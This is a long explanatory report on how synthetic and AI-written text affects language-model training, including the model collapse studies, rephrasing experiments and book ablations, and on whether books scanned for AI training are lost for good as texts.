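They trained models with 9 million to about 125 million parameters from scratch in every round. The starting text was TinyStories, 470 million tokens of stories at a kindergarten reading level. The smallest model began with an average error of 1.82 per token, equivalent to giving the right token a probability of about 16 percent. With replacement, the error rose to 2.39 in the fourth round and 2.91 in the tenth, where the equivalent probability was about 5 percent. With accumulation, the error in the fourth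 round was 1.74, slightly lower than at the start. The larger models followed the same pattern.

That improvement could have come just from the training set growing. To check, the researchers let the replacement set grow at the same rate while still discarding the original stories. The error still rose, to 2.18 by the fourth round, so keeping the original text evidently matters. In this experiment, adding machine text did no harm compared with the starting point, but it's unclear how much better new original text would have been, because the researchers didn't train a model on an equally large amount of it.

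For longer sequences they turned to linear regression, where a formula gives the error exactly. Here a model estimates d unknown numbers from T noisy examples, and the next model learns from examples that the previous one generated. If σ² is the variance of the noise, the error after n rounds is:

- with replacement: σ²d/(T−d−1) × n
- with accumulation: σ²d/(T−d−1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The sum in the second formula never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. With σ² = 1, d = 100 and T = 1,101, the first model's error is 0.1. After ten rounds, the error is 1.0 with replacement and 0.155 with accumulation. The table gives the error as a multiple of the first round's error and includes the version in which the replacement set grows.

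| Round | Replace | Replace with a growing set | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.28 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| No limit | grows steadily | grows slowly | 1.64 |

Accumulation limits the error because each batch makes up a smaller share of the total than the one before. The tenth batch is a tenth of the training set, so its noise shifts the model a tenth as much and adds a hundredth as much squared error. By then the original examples are also only a tenth of the set, yet the error is just 55 percent higher than at the start.

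When the researchers trained image models on photographs of faces, however, accumulation only slowed the decline, and the generated faces no longer seemed to include details such as glasses. That looks like early collapse in Shumailov and colleagues' sense, even though the error stayed far lower than with replacement. Some of the disagreement is about what "collapse" means. Gerstgrasser and colleagues count a model as collapsed only if its error keeps growing, and *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) notes that the field has no general definition.

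OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so the "real" text in this experiment was itself AI-written. The experiment therefore measures what happens when models train on other models' imitations of a source, and can't show whether a human source would have been better than an AI one.

### When a small share does damage

Six months after that reply, however, *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) argued that collapse can occur even when only 1 percent of the training data is synthetic, and that mixing in real data doesn't generally fix it.

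They also used linear regression, with a single round of training on a mixture. If p is the synthetic share, n the number of examples and c² a measure of how far the synthetic data differ from the real data, the error is roughly

σ²d/n + p²c².

More examples shrink the first term towards zero but leave the second unchanged, so the model's error levels off at about p²c². Dohmatob and colleagues call this strong collapse, though it is much milder than the jackrabbit example.

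With σ² = 1, d = 100 and c² = 1, which the paper classes as very low quality, a synthetic share of 1 percent gives an error floor of 0.0001. That floor equals ordinary sampling error only once there are about a million examples. At 10 percent the floor is 0.01 and equals sampling error at about 10,000 examples. At 35 percent it is 0.12 and equals sampling error at about 800. For better synthetic data, with c² = 0.1, the floors are one-tenth as high. The claim about 1 percent is therefore correct, but the harm at that share is very small unless the training set is enormous. Language models do have enormous training sets, though nobody knows what value of c² would describe chatbot text.

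The two regression results are compatible because they assume different kinds of error. Gerstgrasser and colleagues assume that synthetic examples contain only random errors, which average out as data accumulate. Dohmatob and colleagues assume that the errors lean in a consistent direction, which averaging can't correct. Real AI text probably has both kinds. The words that chatbots overuse in biomedical papers are a consistent bias, and so is a factual error common to many models. An invented date that differs each time is closer to random noise.

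The paper's definition of synthetic data covers any training data whose distribution differs from that of the test data, whether or not an AI wrote it. By that definition, law textbooks from 1975 are synthetic if the test consists of questions about current law. The theory is a reason to worry about unrepresentative text of any origin, and old books are unrepresentative of present-day writing in several ways.

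Dohmatob and colleagues tested the idea on language by training GPT-2, a small OpenAI model, on children's stories. A moderate share of synthetic stories slowed the model's improvement as training went on. The language results don't clearly show the plateau that the theory predicts, though the researchers say they expect it eventually. Here too, the stories treated as real came from an AI model, Mixtral.

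Later theoretical work focuses more on where synthetic data come from. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses a network of models that learn from one another's output. Whether a model collapses depends on whether it learns, directly or through other models, from an unstable source. A model trained only on synthetic data doesn't collapse if the source is stable. If real training works similarly, a developer that trains on another model's output should find out what that model learned from and whether it keeps retraining on its own successors' text.

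### Text that developers generate on purpose

In all of these experiments, models write more or less freely and the results are fed back into training. Developers usually make synthetic training text differently, often by having a model rewrite a human-written page as a clear article, a set of questions and answers, or a worked problem. The facts mostly come from the original page, and the developer decides which pages to use and how much of the result to keep.

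Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, ran the largest controlled comparison of training on AI-written text. The team, mostly at Meta, trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on as many as 200 billion tokens. They compared ordinary web pages, web pages rephrased by AI and new AI-written "textbooks", alone and in mixtures. They mainly measured the models' error on human-written test text.

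Models trained on one-third rephrased pages and two-thirds ordinary pages reached the same error five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary pages alone, at least with larger amounts of data. Training on rephrased pages alone was no faster than training on ordinary ones. Training on textbooks alone was clearly worse than training on ordinary pages, and a mixture with two-thirds textbooks was still worse. A mixture with one-third textbooks overtook ordinary pages after about 20 billion tokens. The best share of rephrased text seemed to settle at around 30 percent, but this figure is approximate because the finer search tested no shares between 20 and 50 percent.

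The paper calls this mixed evidence on model collapse, which seems fair. Training on rephrased text showed no sign of the decline that the theory predicts, but training on the generated textbooks did. The obvious difference is that a rephrased page is based on something a person wrote, whereas the model produced the textbooks from a few keywords or an outline and what it had already learned.

The comparison slightly favors rephrasing because the ordinary pages were unfiltered. Some of the benefit may come from cleaning up bad pages, and a developer could also get that benefit by discarding them. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) used stronger baselines. The researchers were mainly at the AI company Hugging Face. Most of their test models had 1.2 billion parameters and trained on 21 billion tokens, half of them rephrased. They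 averaged scores on 12 tests of knowledge, reading and reasoning.

The best ordinary web collection scored 13.8. Mixtures of original web text and pages rewritten as tutorials, lists of questions, tables or mathematics problems scored between 14.3 and 15.3. Without the original text, three of the four formats scored below the ordinary collection, with tutorials dropping to 12.3. The score for mathematics problems barely dropped, to 15.2.

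Rephrasing could also make low-quality pages useful. Without rephrasing, low-quality pages scored 8.8 and high-quality pages scored 11.8. A mixture of high-quality pages and rephrased low-quality ones scored 13.0, still below the best ordinary collection.

Niklaus and colleagues found that any synthetic share from 10 to 90 percent beat the best ordinary collection, and that results peaked between 60 and 80 percent. That peak is at least twice the share that Kang and colleagues recommend. The two studies used different measures, which could explain much of the gap. Kang and colleagues tested how well a model predicts human prose, and training on human prose naturally helps with that. Many of the Hugging Face tests consist of questions, and training on pages rewritten as questions and answers prepares a model for that format. Niklaus and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also found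 that synthetic formats did worse than ordinary web text on tests of everyday common sense, such as choosing how a described situation would continue.

Variety in the generated text mattered more than how closely it followed instructions. In a sample of 1,000, the generating model Qwen 3 followed the instructions for mathematics problems every time, while SmolLM2 produced a complete solution in only 68 percent of cases. Yet models learned more from SmolLM2's output. In a sample of 10,000, more than three-quarters of Qwen 3's texts began with the same word, "Problem". In both studies, a small generator did about as well as one many times larger.

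Companies already use rephrased text on a large scale. In *Nemotron-CC* (2025), Su, Kong and colleagues describe an Nvidia dataset with 4.4 trillion original tokens and 1.9 trillion synthetic ones, making it 30 percent synthetic. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens generated for that model, including about 6.5 trillion of rephrased web pages and about 1 trillion in languages other than English. If all of them went into the 20-trillion-token training mixture, they made up at least 40 percent of it. DatologyAI, which supplied the synthetic text, reports in *BeyondWeb* (2025) that models train up to 7.7 times faster with its method than on open web data. The company sells data preparation, so it has an interest in the result, but the figure falls within the range that Kang and colleagues measured.

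### AI text that arrives unlabelled

AI text from the web could still be harmful even though rephrasing has succeeded. A developer that makes its own synthetic text knows which model wrote it, what page it came from and how much there is, and can throw out a bad batch. It lacks this information about AI-written pages it collects by accident. Such a page may be spam or repeat an error found on thousands of others, but it may also be good, since someone may have checked and edited it before publishing. Gerstgrasser and colleagues list human selection among the things they hadn't tested.

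Very little research measures this case directly. Barbaro, Dyka and Palumbo used a detector from the company UncovAI to sort FineWeb, a filtered collection of web text. They trained models on the original text, on the text without the pages the detector flagged, and on the text with human writing removed instead. The models trained only on human text did better, even though they had less text. This supports avoiding AI text, but a detector may flag dull, formulaic pages whoever wrote them, and removing those would probably help anyway. A convincing experiment would compare AI and human pages of equal quality.

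Ordinary quality filters catch some of the worst material. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) studied tools that website owners use to feed nonsense to AI companies' crawlers. A simple statistical program generates the nonsense by stringing words together, without a language model. FineWeb's filters kept 3 percent of these pages. One page that got through had a sentence about the Red Sox playing the Dutch, and the language filter was 98.5 percent confident that it was English. Filters that can miss text like that have little chance of removing a fluent chatbot article for poor quality.

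Favouring well-connected sites would help more, since Visokay and colleagues attribute about four-fifths of the growth in AI web text to poorly connected ones. But it would also remove small local sites, which may hold some of the rare human material that models lose most easily. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, propose using AI-text detectors instead.

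### How far small-model results carry over

The models in these experiments are much smaller than commercial ones. The Nature paper used a model with 125 million parameters, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues' smallest language model had 9 million. Kang and colleagues describe the leading edge as more than 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens. Their own largest models had about a thirtieth as many parameters, and their largest datasets had about a fiftieth as many tokens.

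It is unclear whether poor synthetic data harms larger models more or less than smaller ones. In Dohmatob and colleagues' theory, it usually harms larger models more, but beyond a certain point the effect can reverse. In their GPT-2 test, which used only synthetic text, deeper models did better than shallow ones up to about 10 billion tokens and worse beyond about 30 billion. Kang and colleagues' results also suggest that larger models tolerate a high share of synthetic text less well. Niklaus and colleagues repeated part of their work with models of up to 6.2 billion parameters, and synthetic text from a small model remained useful.

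Kang and colleagues fitted curves to their results and used the curves to predict the results of much larger training runs. The predictions were accurate to within half a percent in tests, but the tests only doubled the amount of data or increased the model size from 2 billion to 3 billion parameters. They then extended the curves to 8 trillion tokens, 40 times the largest amount they had tried. Such curves often hold up well in this field, so the prediction deserves some weight, but a ratio that works at 3 billion parameters could easily be wrong at 300 billion.

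A second gap in the evidence is between one round of training and many. The large studies of rephrased text trained models only once, while the studies with many generations used small models and usually discarded the original text. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) narrows the gap a little. It describes training GPT-2 through five generations of medical reports, then applying the same design to Qwen3-8B, a model about 65 times larger. However, Qwen3-8B received only light additional training, which is very different from training a model from scratch.

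Developers have trained commercial models such as Trinity Large on trillions of synthetic tokens and still chosen to release them, so sudden, total collapse is unlikely when companies choose their text carefully. These releases are weaker evidence against gradual loss, because a model could get better at mathematics while losing some place names, and standard tests might record only the improvement.

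### What guaranteed human text is worth

The experiments give developers a strong reason to keep human text. In the Nature experiment, keeping 10 percent of the original data prevented most of the damage, and in later experiments keeping all of it limited the error. But old web archives also contain human text, and Shumailov and colleagues recommend access to text that crawlers collected before people began using language models widely.

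Buying more human text to dilute the AI text helps much less than removing AI text. In Dohmatob and colleagues' formula, the lasting error depends on the square of the AI share. If a developer with 32 trillion tokens adds 3 million books, the lasting error falls by about 2 to 4.5 percent, depending on the books' length, whatever the AI share was to begin with. If a fifth of the collection was AI-written and the developer instead removed half of the AI text, the error would fall by nearly 70 percent. The formula comes from a simple regression and won't predict a chatbot's performance, but the gap is so large that filtering would probably still help more in a better model, so a company worried about AI text should spend on filtering first.

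Human-written text is more useful for training when it covers something rare. A model trained on increasing amounts of AI-written text loses uncommon facts before common ones, and rephrasing a page can only restate what the page contains. This would be a good reason to want obscure books, if they contain uncommon facts.

Text known to be written by humans is also useful for testing models, which takes far less of it than training does. Researchers could detect collapse in these experiments because they tested every generation of models on original text they had set aside. A developer whose test text contained a lot of AI writing might see scores improve while its models drifted away from how people write. It would need a test set free of AI writing to notice the drift, and a few thousand books would be plenty.

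## What experiments show about training on books

Researchers usually measure what a kind of text contributes to a model by running an ablation. They train one model on a mixture that includes the text and an otherwise identical model on a mixture without it, then give both the same tests. The difference in scores shows how much the text contributes only if nothing else changed, and something usually has. If the second mixture is smaller, the model may do worse just because it trained on less text. If the researchers replace books with web pages, they learn whether books are better than web pages, rather than how much books contribute. Scores also vary a little by chance between identical training runs, and few researchers can afford to repeat each run.

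Press accounts merge three reasons for wanting books. A book may be better written and organised than most web pages (quality), contain facts or wording that the developer doesn't already have (novelty), or be free of chatbot writing (purity). These reasons predict different results. If books help because of their quality, a famous book should help about as much as an obscure one. If they help because of their novelty, the benefit should shrink as the model's other training text grows. If they help because of their purity, they should help most when the rest of the training text is full of AI writing, and do little for a model trained on web text from 2019.

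### Effects on general test scores

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) ran the standard public experiment on removing categories of text from training data, in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They used the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection from 2020 that includes web pages, books, code, legal texts and research papers. They trained one model with 1.5 billion parameters on the whole collection and nine more that each left out one category. They then trained every model further to answer questions and tested it on 27 question sets.

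Removing the books, about 7 percent of the text, lowered the average score by 2.7 percent. Only removing the Common Crawl web pages, 27 percent of the text, lowered it more, by 4.8 percent. Removing computer code, 19 percent of the text, made almost no difference, so a smaller training set alone can't explain the effect of removing the books.

The results for particular subjects are less reliable than the average over all 27 sets. Without books, scores on common-sense questions fell by 6.5 percent, while scores on questions about books rose by 1 percent. But removing online discussions, only 1 percent of the text, also appeared to lower common-sense scores by 3.5 percent, which is hard to believe for so little text. The absence of AI writing in books can't explain the average result, because the Pile is older than ChatGPT and neither mixture contained much AI writing.

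Meta ran similar tests privately, and an internal document about them became public through the *Kadrey* lawsuit. According to *Inside Meta's secret experiments that improve its AI models* (2025), the company replaced part of its training text with pirated books from LibGen and retrained a Llama model. Replacing text is a cleaner test than removing it because the total amount of text stays the same. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, the model improved by 4.5 percent with science, technology and fiction books, and by 6 percent with fiction alone. On SIQA, which asks about everyday social situations, it improved by up to 5.5 percent.

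The article's example of a BoolQ question is whether elves and humans can mate in *The Lord of the Rings*. A computer scientist interviewed for the article says a model could answer reliably only if it had been trained on Tolkien. But BoolQ normally supplies a passage with each question, so the improvement may have come from better reading comprehension rather than more knowledge, which would fit the explanation that books help because of their quality. The article doesn't give the model's size or say whether Meta repeated the runs, so the gap between 4.5 and 6 percent may be due to chance.

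According to the order in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms Inc*, Meta first downloaded LibGen in October 2022 to see whether the books were worth training on. One employee wrote that the "best resources we can think of are definitely books". ChatGPT didn't come out until November 2022, so Meta wasn't turning to books at that point to avoid chatbot text.

An expert witness for Meta estimated that any single book changes a model's scores on standard tests by less than 0.06 percent, which is no different from noise. This is compatible with a 5 percent gain from a large collection. It also means that a developer can hardly tell from test scores which titles are worth having, which is a good reason to buy whole lists of books instead of choosing each one.

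### Better text or new text

A Norwegian project offers the best evidence for separating the effects of quality and novelty. Norway's National Library has digitised almost every book in Norwegian, and rights holders agreed to let researchers train on protected works to measure their value. De la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, trained models with 7 billion parameters on two collections. The smaller one had 40 billion words of web text, public reports, code and out-of-copyright works. The larger one, with 82 billion words, added protected books and newspapers, and more foreign text to keep the languages in proportion.

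When both models started from scratch and trained for the same number of steps, the one with the larger collection scored 6.73 percent higher on average and ranked higher in all nine groups of skills. The researchers then repeated the comparison starting from Mistral 7B, an existing model probably trained mainly on English text. The difference was very small, and the version without the protected works ranked higher on world knowledge.

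De la Rosa and colleagues suggest two explanations. Mistral may already have been trained on so much text that more of any kind added little, or its training text may have included similar books. The benefit shrank as the amount of other training text grew, which we would expect if books help because they add new material, but not if they help simply because they are well written. This result is discouraging for a developer that already has tens of trillions of tokens, unless the books it buys contain something its other text doesn't.

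The team also continued training the model from the smaller collection on particular kinds of protected text. Newspapers alone raised its average score by 6.37 percent and non-fiction books by 3.22 percent. Fiction lowered it by 1.40 percent, although the model then wrote more varied text. The drop seems to conflict with Meta's result, in which fiction gave the biggest gain.

Repetition may be part of the explanation. Each of these models trained on another 40 billion tokens or so, and the fiction collection had only 5.3 billion words. At 1.5 to 2 tokens a word, that is four or five passes over the novels but only about two over the non-fiction. The choice of tests may also matter, since none of the nine skill groups measures storytelling. The non-fiction gain is also uncertain, because no comparison model got the same extra training on ordinary text.

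*Cloze Encounters* looked for novelty in another way, by hiding a name in a passage from a book and asking GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini models to fill it in. The models did better on books in Books3, the pirated collection, than on books outside it, although a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters showed no advantage. The advantage was larger for less popular titles, perhaps because a model can learn a bestseller's characters from reviews and quotations but can learn a little-known novel's characters only from the novel.

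*Piracy, Proxies, and Performance* objects that recalling a name tests memory and is weak evidence of general ability. That seems right, so the result can't be used as evidence that obscure books make a model cleverer. But a developer that wants a chatbot to know about obscure subjects needs it to remember things, and for that purpose the result is encouraging. Still, recalling a character's name doesn't show that a model could give a usable account of a subject such as medieval marriage law.

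### Long documents, style and smaller languages

Developers often say that books teach models to handle long documents. The judge in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms Inc* accepted this from one of Meta's experts, who called books "long but consistent". *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), which describes an open collection of training text, gives much the same reason for including public-domain books. *Institutional Books* (Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of K2-V2, an open model, used Harvard's scanned volumes as long documents in a late stage of training. These sources show what developers believe, and the belief is plausible, but none of them compares a model trained on the books with one trained without them.

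Training on books doesn't guarantee the skill either. A model can process only a limited stretch of text at once, called its context window. TypewriterLM was trained mostly on Harvard's books, hundreds of thousands of them, but its context window holds only 8,192 tokens, about a thirtieth of an average volume in that collection.

The evidence on style is more direct. GPT-1914 is a 774-million-parameter model trained only on books published between 1880 and 1914. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) reports that it imitated the prose of the period much better than a current model did, but made less sense. In a passage on photography, it wrote that the exposure "must not exceed one second at least". So a small model can learn a style from books before it learns much meaning. This somewhat supports Anthropic's idea that books could improve a model's writing, although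 most customers don't want Edwardian prose.

The Norwegian results are again the most useful for less common languages. Harvard's collection could allow more tests, since half of its volumes are not in English. It covers about 250 languages, but Lowry-Duda and colleagues looked for 30 books in each and found enough in only 82. The two largest models trained on the collection's old books were trained on text that was all or nearly all English.

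### Errors in text recognition

Recognition software converts every scanned book to text, and its errors can make that text much less useful for training. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) measured this effect in *Introducing talkie*, while building a model on text from before 1931. They trained models on different transcriptions of the same old texts and averaged the results of 63 tests. With the same amount of computing, models trained on the output of conventional recognition software achieved 30 percent of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning of the text raised the figure to about 70 percent.

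In one example of poor text recognition, a page of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* has "Emerald Cit4" instead of "Emerald City". Newer recognition programs based on AI models make fewer such mistakes, but Levine and colleagues found that these programs inserted modern facts into the old texts. Clean-looking text can therefore be worse for some purposes than text with obvious errors.

The loss would probably be smaller for the books in the 2026 orders, because type from the 1970s is usually crisper than type from the 1870s and loose pages lie flat in a scanner. If the page images survive, a developer can redo poor transcriptions by running better software on them, without buying the books again. *Common Corpus* (2025) describes a program that marks individual recognition errors, though it is too slow for the largest collections.

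Scanning errors also make it harder to find text that is new to a model. Lowry-Duda and colleagues used a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, to score nearly every paragraph in the Harvard collection by how hard it was to predict, in bits per byte. The typical score fell from about 2.5 for books from the 17th century to 1.4 for the mid-19th and 1.0 for the mid-20th. The decline reflects both changes in language and cleaner scans. The paragraphs with the highest scores were mostly garbled, so a developer that looked for new text by choosing what was hardest for its model to predict would collect mostly scanning errors.

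### Models trained only on old text

Several groups have trained models solely on text from before a chosen date, usually to study the past or to test forecasting with a model that hasn't been trained on the outcomes. Besides the English models, there is a Polish one trained on text from before 1918 (*Wieszcz-XIX*, 2026) and a classical Chinese one with a cutoff of 1840 (*Lüshi-1840*, 2026). Such models come close to showing what a model would be like if its developer cared only about purity.

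The clearest comparison is between talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of text from before 1931, and a model with the same design and computing budget trained on FineWeb, a filtered web collection. The FineWeb model did better on average, but removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models were similar on basic language understanding and arithmetic. FineWeb contains some AI-written pages, so in this case modern subject matter and clean digital text mattered more than avoiding AI-written text.

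In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens and compared it with other models on multiple-choice tests. One test consists of school science questions. Another involves choosing how an everyday situation would continue. For this second test, the researchers removed examples that required modern knowledge and had Claude rewrite some of the rest in the prose of the 1800s. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and guessing would score about 25%.

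| Model | Text up to | Parameters | Easy science questions | Everyday situations | Rewritten in old prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7 | 32.3 | 36.0 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3 | 36.2 | 40.0 |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8 | 51.2 | 52.3 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 billion | 50.8 | 48.2 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4 | 66.2 | 54.0 |

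Qwen3-4B leads talkie by 15 points on everyday situations described in modern English, but by under 2 points when the situations are rewritten in old prose. Much of the apparent weakness of old-text models on this test therefore comes from unfamiliarity with modern English, while modern models are less familiar with old prose. The rewriting may also have changed the difficulty, so the exact figures warrant some caution.

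No change of style would close the gap in science or programming. Given a few examples of Python code, talkie could write some new programs, but only one-line programs or small edits to the examples. In one success, it turned a function for encoding messages into one for decoding them by changing a plus sign to a minus. That is impressive for a model that had supposedly read nothing about digital computers, but it doesn't replace training on code. The models didn't reliably learn about their own era from old text either. When asked about historical events from before its cutoff, the chat version of talkie gave the right year and a correct account for 34.5 percent, and the best version of TypewriterLM did so for 6.2 percent.

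These projects also show how hard it is to keep later text out. Talkie had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal. TypewriterLM had learned about the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced that leak to a publication that the catalogue dated by the year its series began. The same error could let recent volumes of a long-running series past a 2022 cutoff.

Even if every book were dated correctly, that wouldn't keep AI influence out of a finished chatbot. Levine and colleagues used Claude to rate talkie's answers and to hold practice conversations with it. An earlier version of talkie responded in listicles after this stage of training.

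### What nobody has tested

None of these experiments varied the amount of AI writing in the rest of the training text, so none tests purity as a reason for buying books. They give some support to quality and novelty as reasons, though the gains in the Pile and at Meta could reflect either. *Wieszcz-XIX* mentions a series of models, one for each year from 1999 to 2024, that may come closest to a test of purity. Researchers could compare the models from before and after ChatGPT's release, but the later models' training text also covers later events. A better experiment would add the same books to two web collections that differ only in their share of AI text, and test whether the books helped more in the collection with the larger share.

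There is also no published ablation of obscure non-fiction from after 1970, the kind of book that dealers say the buyers want. Open collections mostly stop around 1930 because of copyright. The Norwegian non-fiction comes nearest to this kind of book, since 359,979 titles from a nearly complete national library must include a great many local histories and old manuals. But the results aren't broken down by year or popularity, and the tests measure general skills, so a model could learn a lot of local history without scoring higher.

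A proper test would need questions that only such books can answer. Researchers could take a few thousand titles like those in the bulk orders, train a model on half of them, and ask it about facts from both halves. They would also have to check whether outdated text harms the model. Longpre and colleagues found that models did worse when the training text was older or newer than the test material. Further training on the task didn't fix this, and the effect was stronger in their larger model.

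## Whether books are being lost for good

If buyers want obscure books because the text is hard to find elsewhere, they want the books whose destruction could do the most harm. Dealers, librarians and reporters have warned of lost books, but they use "lost" to mean several different things.

### Copies, editions, texts and access

Cutting up a book destroys that copy. If no other copy of its edition survives, the edition is lost too, and if no edition of the work survives anywhere, the text is lost as well. If the text survives only where the public can't read it, the public loses access to it.

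*Last Copies* (Connaway, O'Neill and Prabha, 2006) illustrates the difference between losing an edition and losing a text with *The Expedition of Humphry Clinker*, an 18th-century novel by Tobias Smollett. O'Neill had found 43 editions with practically identical text. For 12 of them, including one printed in Manchester in 1841, only one library in a huge shared catalogue listed a copy. But 371 libraries held the novel in some edition. If the one listed copy of the Manchester edition were destroyed, that edition could be lost, but readers would still have practically the same text in other editions.

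Even a copy of a common book can contain evidence that no other copy has. SmarterArticles cites guidance from an international library federation that a scan may fail to record details such as bookplates, owners' signatures, library stamps and booksellers' pencilled codes. Some of these would show up in page images, but bookplates might not, because owners usually paste them inside the front board of a hardback, and the scanning proposal for Anthropic's books mentions covers only for softcovers. Text-recognition software would probably skip or garble handwriting in the margins. For Reading Addicts' *Are AI Companies Really Buying and Destroying Books?* (2026) adds pressed flowers and forgotten train tickets to the list of what could be lost.

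Companies that cut up books destroy those copies. Most people seem to fear that the texts themselves are being lost, which is much harder to establish.

### What protects a book printed since 1970

Most books published since 1970 had print runs of hundreds or thousands, so destroying one copy rarely endangers the text. Legal deposit, which requires publishers to give copies of their books to certain libraries, also protects many titles. British publishers must send one copy to the British Library within a month of publication, and five other libraries can each claim one. German publishers must send two to the German National Library, which has sites in Leipzig and Frankfurt, and state laws generally require more for regional libraries. *Strength in Numbers* (2016), a study of British research libraries by OCLC, the cooperative that runs the shared catalogue WorldCat, credits legal deposit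 with helping to build their collections.

Legal deposit should cover most of the books in the German orders. West Germany made deposit in Frankfurt compulsory in 1969, close to the start of the period the buyers preferred. The books also had ISBNs, and publishers who registered those probably knew about legal deposit. A regional history from 1985 that sat unsold in a shop for 20 years is therefore probably in at least one national library, where readers can consult but not borrow it.

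Other libraries add to this protection, but more unevenly. OCLC's *Understanding the Collective Collection* reports that for any two large research libraries, about eight in ten of the books in their combined collections are in only one of them. Libraries together therefore hold far more titles than any one of them, but they often lack the second copy that would make a title safe. Scans also help. The same work projected that by June 2014 HathiTrust, a digital library shared by research libraries, would contain more than 60 percent of the older print collections of the main North American research libraries. Readers can't open most of the copyrighted books in HathiTrust, but libraries control the files.

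Copies still on sale are the weakest protection against a book being lost, because the bulk buyers can buy those too. According to World of Books' *Our 2025 Sustainability Report*, that company alone "rehomed" 31.8 million used books in 2025, more than ten times the estimated 3 million books in the bulk orders. Most of the rehomed books were presumably common titles, and some may have gone for scanning, since World of Books was also one of Anthropic's suppliers.

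### What escapes

Legal deposit has large gaps. The Netherlands and Switzerland, where dealers reported bulk orders or enquiries, have no national deposit law and rely mainly on agreements with publishers. In the United States, publishers are supposed to send two copies to the Library of Congress, but the library keeps only what it selects. In Valancourt Books v. Garland (2023), a federal appeals court held that the government could not demand free copies from a small publisher that printed its books to order.

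Self-published books and local histories often go undeposited even where legal deposit laws are strong, because authors may not know they have to submit copies and libraries may not know the books exist. There may also be very few copies to begin with. Digital Printer's *A leaner book publishing sector would be a greener one* cites a trade association's figure that, about a decade earlier, 60,000 of the roughly 86,000 titles published in Britain in a year sold no more than 20 copies. A title with 20 buyers, none of them a library, could plausibly disappear within a generation even if AI companies destroyed no copies.

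Library coverage is also weak for grey literature, meaning reports, conference papers and other material issued outside ordinary publishing. *Les livres rares, nouvelle matière première pour l'intelligence artificielle* (Desneuf, 2026) lists half-century-old conference proceedings, Catalan political treatises and manuals in Bulgarian among the books that bulk buyers wanted. A society that printed 150 copies of its proceedings for attendees might never have sent one to a national library.

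Losses are harder to assess for books in languages with few readers abroad. Between 2001 and 2018, Cornell University's library added 1,232 books in Khmer, the main language of Cambodia, and no other library in WorldCat held 817 (66 percent) of them. Libraries in Cambodia may well hold many of these books without listing them in WorldCat, but a researcher outside the country couldn't easily find out.

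### What library catalogues show about last copies

The two best-known counts of scarce books both use the WorldCat catalogue from January 2005. Connaway and colleagues found that 24 million of its 54 million records, or 44 percent, described items held by only one member library. *Books without Boundaries* (Lavoie and Schonfeld, 2006) counted only printed books and grouped the editions of each work together. Of about 26 million works, 9.5 million, or 36 percent, were each held by only one library. Only 2.4 million had at least 50 library copies, and 301,000 had at least 500. Bernstein, in *From the Ubiquitous to the Nonexistent*, drew a random sample from the catalogue and found the same pattern: the great majority of items were each held by very few libraries.

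These percentages include much material that most people wouldn't call books. Lavoie and Schonfeld examined 100 of the works that only one library held. About half were in languages other than English. Many of the English ones seemed to be locally produced ephemera, though a few were ordinary 20th-century books from regular publishers.

Connaway and colleagues looked more closely at Vanderbilt University in Tennessee, whose libraries had about 1.5 million items in the catalogue. For 23,267 of them, the catalogue listed no other library. The researchers removed everything dated 1995 or later, because other libraries might not have catalogued their copies yet, which left 18,740 items. More than half of those were manuscripts, mostly theses by Vanderbilt students. The remaining 8,589 were books, about 0.6 percent of the collection.

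Many of the 8,589 books were safe too. Some records were duplicates, where a spelling mistake made one book look like two. Others described unusual editions of texts that many libraries held, or journal articles bound together and catalogued as a book. The texts that did seem at risk were "old, short, and foreign", such as an Icelandic translation of Mark Twain's *A Tramp Abroad*. The median date of the 8,589 books was 1928, and 30 percent were pamphlets. For foreign books, "last copy" often meant only the last one in North America.

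This is fairly reassuring about the bulk orders, because the typical last copy is too old to have an ISBN. But the researchers chose to inspect books that looked interesting, so their work can't show what share of texts is at risk. The libraries of one American university also may not resemble others. The counts are more than 20 years old, and libraries have discarded many printed books since then.

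A catalogue can also list books that are no longer there. Connaway and colleagues cite a study of 1,935 books from 1851 to 1939 in Ohio libraries, in which the libraries had lost or got rid of 12 percent of the books. If each listed copy independently has a 12 percent chance of being gone, the chance that every copy is gone is 1.4 percent for a book with two listed copies and 0.2 percent for a book with three. The real risk is probably higher, since libraries tend to discard the same unpopular books. Teper warns that libraries rely on holdings records to decide which books to keep, even though many of them know the records are inaccurate.

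### How many texts could be lost

None of these counts shows how many of the books bought in bulk were the last copies of their titles, which is the number that matters most for those orders. If a company pulps a dealer's copy of a book that a library also holds, the text survives. It disappears only if no library has the title and nobody else owns a copy, and library catalogues can't list books that no library holds.

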